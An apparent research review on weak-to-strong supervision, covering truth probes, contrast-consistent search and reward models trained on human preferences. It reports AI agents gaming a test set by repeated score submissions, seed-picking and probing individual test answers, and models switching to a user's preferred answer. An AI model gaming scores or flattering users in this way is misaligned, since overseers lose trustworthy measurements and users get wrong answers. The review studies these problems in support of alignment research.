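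In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined where in a model the truth direction appears. A language model processes text in successive layers, each with its own features. They trained a separate probe on each of the 32 layers of a Llama 3.1 8B chat model and scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

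On plain statements about cities, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4. But from layers 4 to 10, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." To see how this can happen, let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe can succeed on plain statements by reading either

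$$\tau \quad\text{or}\quad \tau p,$$

because the two are equal whenever $p = 1$. On negated statements they are opposite. In this material, $\tau p$ may amount to little more than whether the city and the country belong together.

At layer 7, the direction for $\tau p$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the direction for $\tau$ for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the direction for $\tau$ had the larger share. These shares come closer to measuring salience than the probe's accuracy does. They suggest that truth is not salient in the early layers, even where a probe on plain statements has almost perfect accuracy.

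When harder statements required the model to count how many of five cities were in a given country, or to check a sum, truth became readable only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts. Telling the model to judge whether the statement was correct changed the directions and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

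Other studies also find partial transfer. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes carried over between general-knowledge quizzes but not to specialized subjects. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on word definitions, which cover many subjects, transferred better than probes trained on the locations of cities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that whether a probe works on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe.

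All of these probes were trained on correct labels, so their successes show that truth is decodable. Their failures are evidence about salience, because if truth were a single prominent direction, a probe trained on statements about cities would probably learn it rather than something narrower.

### Do truth probes detect dishonesty?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on truth and lying. They first collected true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fictional worlds and ethics. In the chat model Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the other four.

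They then asked the model science and math questions twice, the second time with an invented user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. The truth probes detected these lies with an AUROC of only about 0.55. Probes trained on the lies themselves scored above 0.95, so the features contained the information needed to detect the lies, but not along the directions that distinguish true statements from false ones.

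Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing honesty, because it compares the model's answer with its earlier one. But it uses the earlier answer as a proxy for belief. A model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics might have revised its estimate, in which case the new answer isn't a lie.

In a second test, the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements violated the instruction and counted as lies. The truth probes again scored about 0.55. Yet one probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones. But "truth" is an odd name for this probe's target, because to succeed on every dataset the probe has to favor true statements in ordinary text and false ones after the instruction to be dishonest.

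The model may also make little use of the general directions when it answers. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's features along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers. Pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

Chat training seems to make this kind of lying harder to detect with probes trained on other kinds of truth. These probes detected the switched answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Weak-to-strong students usually start from pretrained models, so 0.74 is the more relevant figure, but detection at that level is still far from reliable.

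### How does contrast-consistent search look for truth without labels?

Searching for a concept without labels is a stricter test of its salience. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" CCS turns it into two texts, one ending in "Yes" ($x^+$) and one ending in "No" ($x^-$), and runs both through the model. It subtracts the average features of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise a probe could simply detect the last word. It then trains a linear probe, whose output $p$ lies between 0 and 1, to minimize

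$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

summed over all the questions. The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second term rules out the lazy solution of answering 0.5 to everything. The result divides the questions into two groups, and someone still has to determine which group is "yes."

CCS outperformed asking the model directly on a range of standard datasets. The hope was that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the formula places almost no restriction on what the probe finds. Let $h$ be any property that a question either has ($h = 1$) or lacks ($h = 0$), such as containing an even number of words. Now consider a probe with

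$$p(x^+) = h, \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h.$$

If the question has the property, the outputs are 1 and 0. The first term is $[1 - (1 - 0)]^2 = 0$, and the second is $\min\{1, 0\}^2 = 0$. If the question lacks the property, the outputs are 0 and 1, and both terms are again zero. A probe for even word counts therefore scores as well on this formula as a perfect probe for truth.

A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. Starting from any probe, one can replace $p$ with $1 - p$ on whichever questions one likes. The two outputs still fit together equally well, so the probe can produce any division of the questions at no cost. (This requires a small correction to the second term, which in its original form favors low outputs.)

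The theorems show that the formula can't be what makes CCS find truth, though they don't show that training would find such a probe or that a linear probe could express it. If CCS does find truth, the reason must be which features the probe picks up most easily, meaning their salience.

An analysis by Scott Emmons, which Farquhar and colleagues cite, supports this. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which a set of features varies most. When applied to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" texts, PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments, even though it ignores consistency. This weakens the case for CCS as a method, but it also suggests that truth must have been close to the most prominent difference in those datasets.

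### What happens when something else is more prominent?

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla and the task of classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. They added a distracting word, randomly either "Banana" or "Shed," to the end of each text. PCA and another clustering method then sorted the texts by the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. CCS's results varied with its random starting point, and many of its probes detected the added word with 100% accuracy.

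A real dataset is unlikely to contain such a distraction, so the next experiment used a person's opinion. The prompt described a character named Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The methods learned to predict Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

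Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text, rather than what Alice believed.

A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the example being tested. The task was to identify the topic of a text. Earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice, who disliked capitalism, answering correctly except when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct answer.

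Ordinary probes trained on correct labels worked well throughout. The right answer was therefore still decodable when the label-free methods missed it.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that better consistency tests could separate the truth from Alice's opinion. Predicting text from the internet requires a model to represent the beliefs of many people, including political groups and followers of various superstitions, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. They also expect there to be far too many such features for researchers to list them all and pick out the right one.

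### How could a linear probe detect the banana?

The banana result led to a dispute on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Marks, who helped develop the city probes, objected that the result looked impossible because a probe that detects "Banana" gives the same output for both texts in a pair, since both end in the same word. If both outputs are 1, the first term of the CCS formula is $[1 - (1 - 1)]^2 = 1$, its worst possible value.

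Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Farquhar paper, replied that the probe had learned to give a high output when the text contains "positive" and "Banana," or "negative" and "Shed," and a low output otherwise. The two texts in a pair get opposite outputs, as the formula requires, and the probe still sorts the pairs by the added word.

Such a combination is an exclusive or (XOR), like the "same sign" concept described earlier. A linear probe can't compute an XOR from two separate features, so it can find one only if the model already has a feature for it. Shah claimed that language models often have such features, even for combinations with no obvious use.

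Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tried to disprove this but ended up conceding. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, some of them negated, and trained probes on the features of Llama 2 13B. The probes could detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. The same was true of every other combination Marks tried. One commenter used a different model and Amazon product reviews labeled by sentiment, and could reach only 75% accuracy on the combination, despite more than 90% on each feature alone.

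If these combinations were as prominent as the concepts they combine, probes would hardly ever transfer. A probe trained only on Alice's statements would rely equally on "true" and on "true or Bob, but not both." On Bob's statements the two would cancel out, and the probe would do no better than chance. But a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked fine on Bob's. The likely explanation, which Shah favored, is that models represent the combinations more weakly. A language model's features may therefore contain an enormous number of decodable concepts, of which only a small share are salient.

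Commenters also disagreed about how salient truth is. One guessed that truth was among the 50 most salient features when a model reads a statement about a city. Another expected more basic properties to come first, such as the language of the sentence or whether it ends with the name of a country. The second commenter granted that truth is very prominent within the city datasets, but these contain little except true and false sentences of the same form. Truth would probably stand out much less across all the text a model reads.

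### What competes with truth in more realistic material?

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on material where other salient concepts compete with truth. They used pretrained Llama models without chat training. They tried asking the models directly, prompting with random or self-generated labels, CCS and PCA. They also trained a probe on labeled comparisons of numbers, hoping that what it learned about truth on easy questions would carry over to difficult ones.

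In the math test described earlier, the character who endorsed a randomly chosen solution was a professor. The endorsement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. When the test instead altered punctuation, such as by adding exclamation points, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. When it changed the tense of one solution, most stayed within 2 points.

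The order makes sense if, as Canavan and colleagues propose, an endorsement is more salient to the model than punctuation, and punctuation more salient than tense. But a professor's opinion, unlike an exclamation point, is also good evidence about the right answer in ordinary text. A model that follows the professor may be using the opinion as evidence of the truth, and without labels it cannot learn that the opinion is worthless as a clue in this dataset. Either way, a human supervisor gets answers that drift toward what people in the prompt believe.

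The political statements are a clearer case of two competing concepts, since their factual correctness is unrelated to their leaning. Nearly all the methods tracked leaning even when the model was prompted for correctness, and the only exceptions were ensembles of PCA probes. When the model was prompted for leaning, every method tracked it.

The prompt therefore wasn't enough to make the model rely on truth rather than leaning. However, the comparison can't fully separate salience from knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether many of the claims are accurate, whereas their leaning is often clear from the wording. A stronger model might do better just because it has learned more facts.

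The study also mixed math problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. Ideally, a method would be confident about the math and uncertain about the politics. Every label-free or easy-to-hard method was about as confident about the politics as about the math, or more so. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same team, a method that repeatedly relabels its own examples ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

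### Can ensembles or easy labels help?

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine many probes, in case some of them track the truth even though the most salient concept is something else. They used up to 256 probes, either random directions or the directions along which the features vary most. In one version, they added the probes one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the combination so far on more than half of the examples.

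The other remedy uses easy questions that people can label correctly. A probe can learn from those labels while also satisfying the CCS formula on the difficult questions. Alternatively, researchers can use the easy questions to weight the probes in an ensemble. The label-free part is supposed to find concepts that matter in the difficult material, and the easy labels are supposed to rule out the wrong ones.

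Both remedies sometimes helped, but not reliably. The ensembles of PCA probes avoided picking up political leaning, but on the news comments they still picked up toxicity instead of sexual explicitness. An alternative normalization method, designed to reduce distractions, made no appreciable difference to the professor problem.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against. They acknowledge that their results don't cover finetuning or weak-to-strong training. A weak teacher supplies labels for the difficult questions themselves, which is more guidance than any of their methods had, except the ceilings trained on correct labels.

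How much that guidance helps depends on the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher labels the political statements with 70% accuracy. If its mistakes are random, its labels match the truth 70% of the time and political leaning only 50% of the time, so they point the student toward the truth. But suppose it errs only by following political leaning. Leaning gives the correct label for half of the statements, so all the teacher's mistakes fall in the other half, where it follows leaning 60% of the time. Its labels then match leaning 80% of the time and the truth only 70%. A student that learned leaning would agree with this teacher more often than one that learned the truth, but it would be right about only half of the statements.

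## Do human preferences and intent behave like object classes?

Whether a reply to a request is good depends on what the person wanted, whereas a factual claim is true or false no matter who asks about it. Researchers can't directly observe what a person wanted, so they usually show people two replies, ask which is better, and treat the choice as evidence of intent.

### How does a model learn what people prefer?

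The model that learns from these choices is called a reward model. Each training example consists of a conversation $d$, two possible replies $c_1$ and $c_2$, and a label for the one a person preferred. The model gives each reply a score $r$ and predicts

$$P(c_2 \text{ is preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(d,c_2)-r(d,c_1))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers then train a chatbot to write replies that score highly. Burns and colleagues skipped this step and measured only how often the reward model picked the reply people had preferred.

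Of the tasks that weak-to-strong researchers have measured, this task is the closest to human intent. Its labels reflect what people wanted, and developers use the resulting scores to steer real chatbots.

Raters' preferences are an imperfect stand-in for human intent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several common distortions, such as raters favoring longer answers or preferring a fluent wrong answer to a correct one. Some requests also have no single best reply, because users differ in how much detail they want. A rater who didn't write the request also has to guess what its author meant.

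*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions from disagreement caused by people's different beliefs and experiences. A student can average out careless mistakes given enough labels, but when raters want different things, there may be no single concept for it to learn. ImageNet largely avoided this problem because its creators kept only photographs whose label most annotators accepted.

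### The contrast in 2023

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap on language benchmarks. On the preference data used to train ChatGPT, students still beat their teachers, but they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller than the student.

When the task is to choose between two replies, the student's gain in accuracy over the teacher equals the share of pairs where it corrects the teacher's mistake minus the share where it changes a correct choice to a wrong one. A small gain can mean either that the student copies nearly all of the teacher's choices or that its corrections and new mistakes almost cancel out. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers on preferences, as they did on the benchmarks, but the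 lower agreement evidently didn't bring the same benefit on preferences.

One would expect this result if preferences were less salient than the concepts in the benchmarks. But the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the benchmark students stopped training when their agreement with held-out teacher labels peaked, while the preference students trained for a full pass through the data. This difference probably explains little of the gap in results, since stopping at the best possible moment raised PGR on preferences by only about five points.

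Pretraining leakage on the benchmarks may explain more. Burns and colleagues list the reason for the contrast as an open question.

### Did further training make preferences more salient?

Burns and colleagues trained their models further on the conversations without the preference labels, which raised PGR on preferences by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They took the idea for this generative finetuning from Radford and colleagues, who found in 2017 that a model trained on the text of online reviews came to represent whether a review was positive. The text that Burns and colleagues used included every candidate reply, even those that raters had ranked worst.

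Also choosing the best stopping point, which requires correct labels, brought PGR to 30–40%, competitive with the results on benchmarks and chess.

PGR can rise without any increase in salience. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student 61.5% and the ceiling 75%, so PGR is 10%. If extra training makes the student and the ceiling model each two points more accurate, PGR rises to 3.5/17, or about 21%, even though the weak labels are no more effective than before. The teachers in the main comparison didn't have the extra training, so a similar effect could have inflated the result.

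In one version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues also gave the teachers the same extra training, and PGR still improved. That makes the salience explanation more convincing, because a uniform improvement in all three models would have left PGR unchanged.

It doesn't rule out leakage, since people or stronger models wrote some of the replies. A student that learns to predict such replies may assign higher probability to good ones, which would help it predict what raters prefer even without being shown their choices. If the benefit comes from seeing replies better than the student could write, it will disappear for future systems once no person or other model can write such replies. Ordinary replies should be enough if the benefit comes from familiarity with conversations.

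Burns and colleagues suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, which would test for leakage. A second test would train probes on correct preference labels before and after generative finetuning, using either a handful of labels or thousands. If finetuning raised accuracy much more with a handful, that would be direct evidence of greater salience. Without either test, we know that unlabeled text can make weak supervision more effective, but we don't know why it does.

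### What do noisy labels do to the ceiling?

The "correct" labels in these experiments are human judgements. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabeled pairs of replies without help from a language model matched the original human labels only 76% to 81% of the time. Language models guided by people matched them up to 93% of the time, so some of the disagreement was probably avoidable error.

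If a share $\rho$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ appears to have an accuracy of

$$\rho + (1-2\rho)\,a.$$

With 15% of labels wrong, a perfect model would score 85%, and models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would score 71% and 64%. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to seven. PGR becomes harder to measure reliably, though it stays the same on average because the student's gain shrinks by the same proportion.

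Noise in the training labels can make the ceiling model less accurate, which raises PGR without any improvement in the student. A student can even beat the ceiling model, perhaps because the teacher's probabilities are less erratic than individual human choices.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested two pairs of models on six preference datasets, where small gaps again made PGR unreliable. These are the results for ordinary weak-to-strong training on the three datasets about helpfulness:

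| Models | Dataset | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B to 8B | HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 1.7 points | 32% |
| Llama, 1B to 8B | Anthropic Helpful | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 3.1 points | 99% |
| Llama, 1B to 8B | UltraFeedback | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 1.7 points | 73% |
| Qwen, 1.7B to 8B | HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% | −3.1 points | −88% |
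| Qwen, 1.7B to 8B | Anthropic Helpful | 71.1% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.5 points | 173% |
| Qwen, 1.7B to 8B | UltraFeedback | 77.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% | −0.4 points | −89% |

The PGR of 173% comes from a gap of 0.26 points between teacher and ceiling, or about six of the 2,332 test pairs. Across all six datasets, Llama students gained 2.6 points on average, while Qwen students lost 0.2. Unlike the students of Burns and colleagues, these had already been trained as chatbots, so preferences may have been salient to them from the start. The gains were still small, largely because the teachers were already close to the ceiling.

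Ceilings between 71% and 79% are close to the rate at which the Skywork annotators matched earlier labels, so they don't necessarily mean that the models failed to understand helpfulness. On two of the three harmlessness datasets, the ceilings were between 88% and 92%, perhaps because people agree more readily about which reply is safer.

Estimates of the noise vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic tool to flag suspicious labels from human raters. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The HH-RLHF figure can't be a rate of random error. If it were, even a perfect model would score only 61%, but the models of Le and colleagues scored above 70% on test data from the same collection. The figure may be high partly because Pan and colleagues label replies individually,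 so a decent reply that lost to a better one can look mislabeled.

Pan and colleagues also point out that errors are more likely on complex or ambiguous requests. The ceiling model, like a student, can learn systematic errors. If raters favor long answers regardless of quality, the ceiling model will too, and a student with a PGR of 100% may have learned the bias along with the preference. PGR measures progress toward the raters' choices, which isn't always progress toward what users want.

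### Can better methods close the gap?

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) revisited chat preferences, using copies of Claude to search for methods that raise PGR. The teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a pretrained Qwen model with 4 billion. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test data also included pairs from two other benchmarks.

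Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand. Their best PGR was 0.23. The nine copies of Claude then ran experiments for a combined 800 hours and reached 0.97.

The hand-tuned results complicate the contrast from 2023. The researchers also tested whether models could judge the correctness of mathematical solutions and computer programs, and most of the hand-tuned methods scored only around 0.2 on those tests too, so preferences were not unusually hard. The researchers had made sure that memorized pretraining data couldn't solve any of the tests. The low scores therefore fit the idea that leakage had raised benchmark scores in 2023, although the models and methods had also changed.

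The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test set. Some retrained models with many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic reports disqualifying the cheating it detected.

Applying the methods to new tasks was a better test. The researchers allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about twice as high as the best hand-tuned result. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

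Several of the methods that the agents found rely on what the student already represents. One of them, with a PGR of 0.93 on preferences, works roughly as follows:

1. It uses contrast-consistent search to find a direction in the student's features that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. The teacher's labels determine only which end of the direction means "better."
2. It compares the answers from this direction with the teacher's labels, and gives little weight to examples where they disagree.
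3. It trains the student briefly on the reweighted examples.
4. It makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves toward those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places. This step uses no labels.
5. It repeats the process with 16 random seeds and combines the predictions.

As with truth, consistency alone doesn't identify the intended concept, because a student that always chose the longer reply would also pass the consistency test. The method therefore works only if helpfulness is already prominent in the student's features, or if the teacher's labels are good enough to steer the student away from other concepts such as length.

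Another method, called EM Posterior, uses the student's opinions instead of a direction in its features. It asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders, and treats the answers as a prior. It also estimates how reliable the teacher is on each type of example. It then combines the two with Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid w, m) \propto P(w \mid y)\,P(y \mid m),$$

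where $y$ is the correct answer, $w$ is the teacher's label and $m$ is how strongly the student favors one reply. The student trains on the resulting probabilities, and the method then updates them using the trained student's predictions. Its PGR on preferences was 0.78.

Suppose the teacher labels reply B as better and is right 60% of the time on similar pairs. If the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, the combined probability for A is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73%, so the method reverses the teacher's label. If the student gives A only a 52% chance, the combined probability falls to 42% and the label stands. The method can therefore correct the teacher only where the student already gives the other reply a clearly higher probability.

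### What happened with Claude Sonnet 4?

The researchers tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using one of Anthropic's own preference datasets and its production training system. Their best version improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic describes this as a test of the most effective method, but the more detailed account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues identifies it as EM Posterior.)

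They attribute the failure to weak preferences in the pretrained model. When asked to choose between A and B, the model rarely favored one reply strongly enough to correct the labels, like the student above with a 52% preference. They suspect they asked the wrong way, since they tried only one-word answers and didn't let the model reason first.

That explanation is plausible because internal coherence maximization had already elicited useful preference labels from a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. That method shows the model many other examples alongside each pair, which may make it clearer what "better" means. But the two experiments may not have used the same kind of comparisons, and production data may contain more pairs of almost equally good replies.

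### Are preferences hard to find, or were the methods poor?

The rise from 0.23 to 0.97 suggests that the hand-tuned methods were a large part of the problem. The teacher and the pretrained student were the same throughout, so the student's original features can't explain why those methods did so much worse. Even if the search inflated the final score a lot, the student evidently learned much more about preferences with better training.

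The failures suggest that these methods also need the concept to be fairly salient. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the method that failed on code relies heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. The Sonnet trial failed for a similar reason.

Overfitting to one dataset could contribute too. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents search for ways to reduce problems such as deception and flattery. Searching against several benchmarks produced methods that also worked on an unseen benchmark, but searching against only one did not. The preference search optimized a single PGR, but that PGR was measured on a mixture of test datasets, which offered some protection against overfitting.

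Separate evidence suggests that ordinary preferences are highly salient to large models. In random-label tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, a single example brought Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labeled examples. On grade-school mathematics, where they used a smaller Llama model, accuracy leveled off at about 61% with random labels but reached 68% with correct ones. By this measure, the preference task needed less guidance than the mathematics task, which has objective answers.

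But these preferences probably include an easy part that most people share and a harder part on which they differ. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of correct training labels more than tenfold, accuracy on both tasks rose by about ten points, while the label-free methods mostly didn't improve. They think the larger training runs taught the models something new.

Both readings of the Anthropic study therefore have some support, and they are compatible. Better methods can exploit a shared idea of helpfulness that ordinary training leaves partly unused, but there is much less to exploit when the student doesn't clearly favor one answer. The low PGRs of 2023 aren't good evidence that preferences in general lack salience. Yao and colleagues' finding that late pretraining snapshots beat their teachers on both helpfulness and harmlessness also supports this conclusion.

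### Is there one concept of preference to find?

The meaning of "the better reply" can change from one dataset to another, unlike that of the class "spaniel." HelpSteer3 contains graded judgements from several human raters, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4. The preferred reply was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in the three helpfulness datasets of Le and colleagues, but in only 34% to 43% of pairs in their three harmlessness datasets, perhaps because a short refusal is often safer. A student that learned to judge replies by length from one kind of data would do worse than chance on the other.

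Le and colleagues tested how well students trained on one dataset did on others of the same broad kind. On average, the students scored 6.4 points below a model trained on correct labels from the new dataset. A model trained on correct labels from the original dataset fell 5.2 points short, so most of the gap came from the change of dataset and only about 1.2 points came from the weak labels.

To reduce this extra loss, Le and colleagues penalized students when their final-layer features drifted too far from those they had before training. The part of the shortfall due to weak labels fell from 1.2 points to 0.2. Too strong a penalty lowered accuracy, presumably because the students then couldn't adapt to the task. The improvement suggests that the original features contained information about preferences that ordinary weak-to-strong training damaged. But the penalty couldn't remove the differences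 between datasets, which include the requests, the style of the replies and the raters' standards, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) found a related limit using linear reward models on frozen Llama features, a setup much like the DINO probes. To do well on a new dataset, a model needed training comparisons that covered the relevant differences between replies, as well as a clear separation between good and bad replies.

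Individual intent is harder still to learn. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, point out that most tests of reward models assume everyone shares the same preference. They built 1,097 test cases across chat, writing, reasoning and safety in which preferences vary. The best of the 24 reward models they tested chose the right reply only 49% of the time. A student that matched the average rater perfectly could still choose the wrong reply for a particular user, because the average rater's choices don't show what that user wants.
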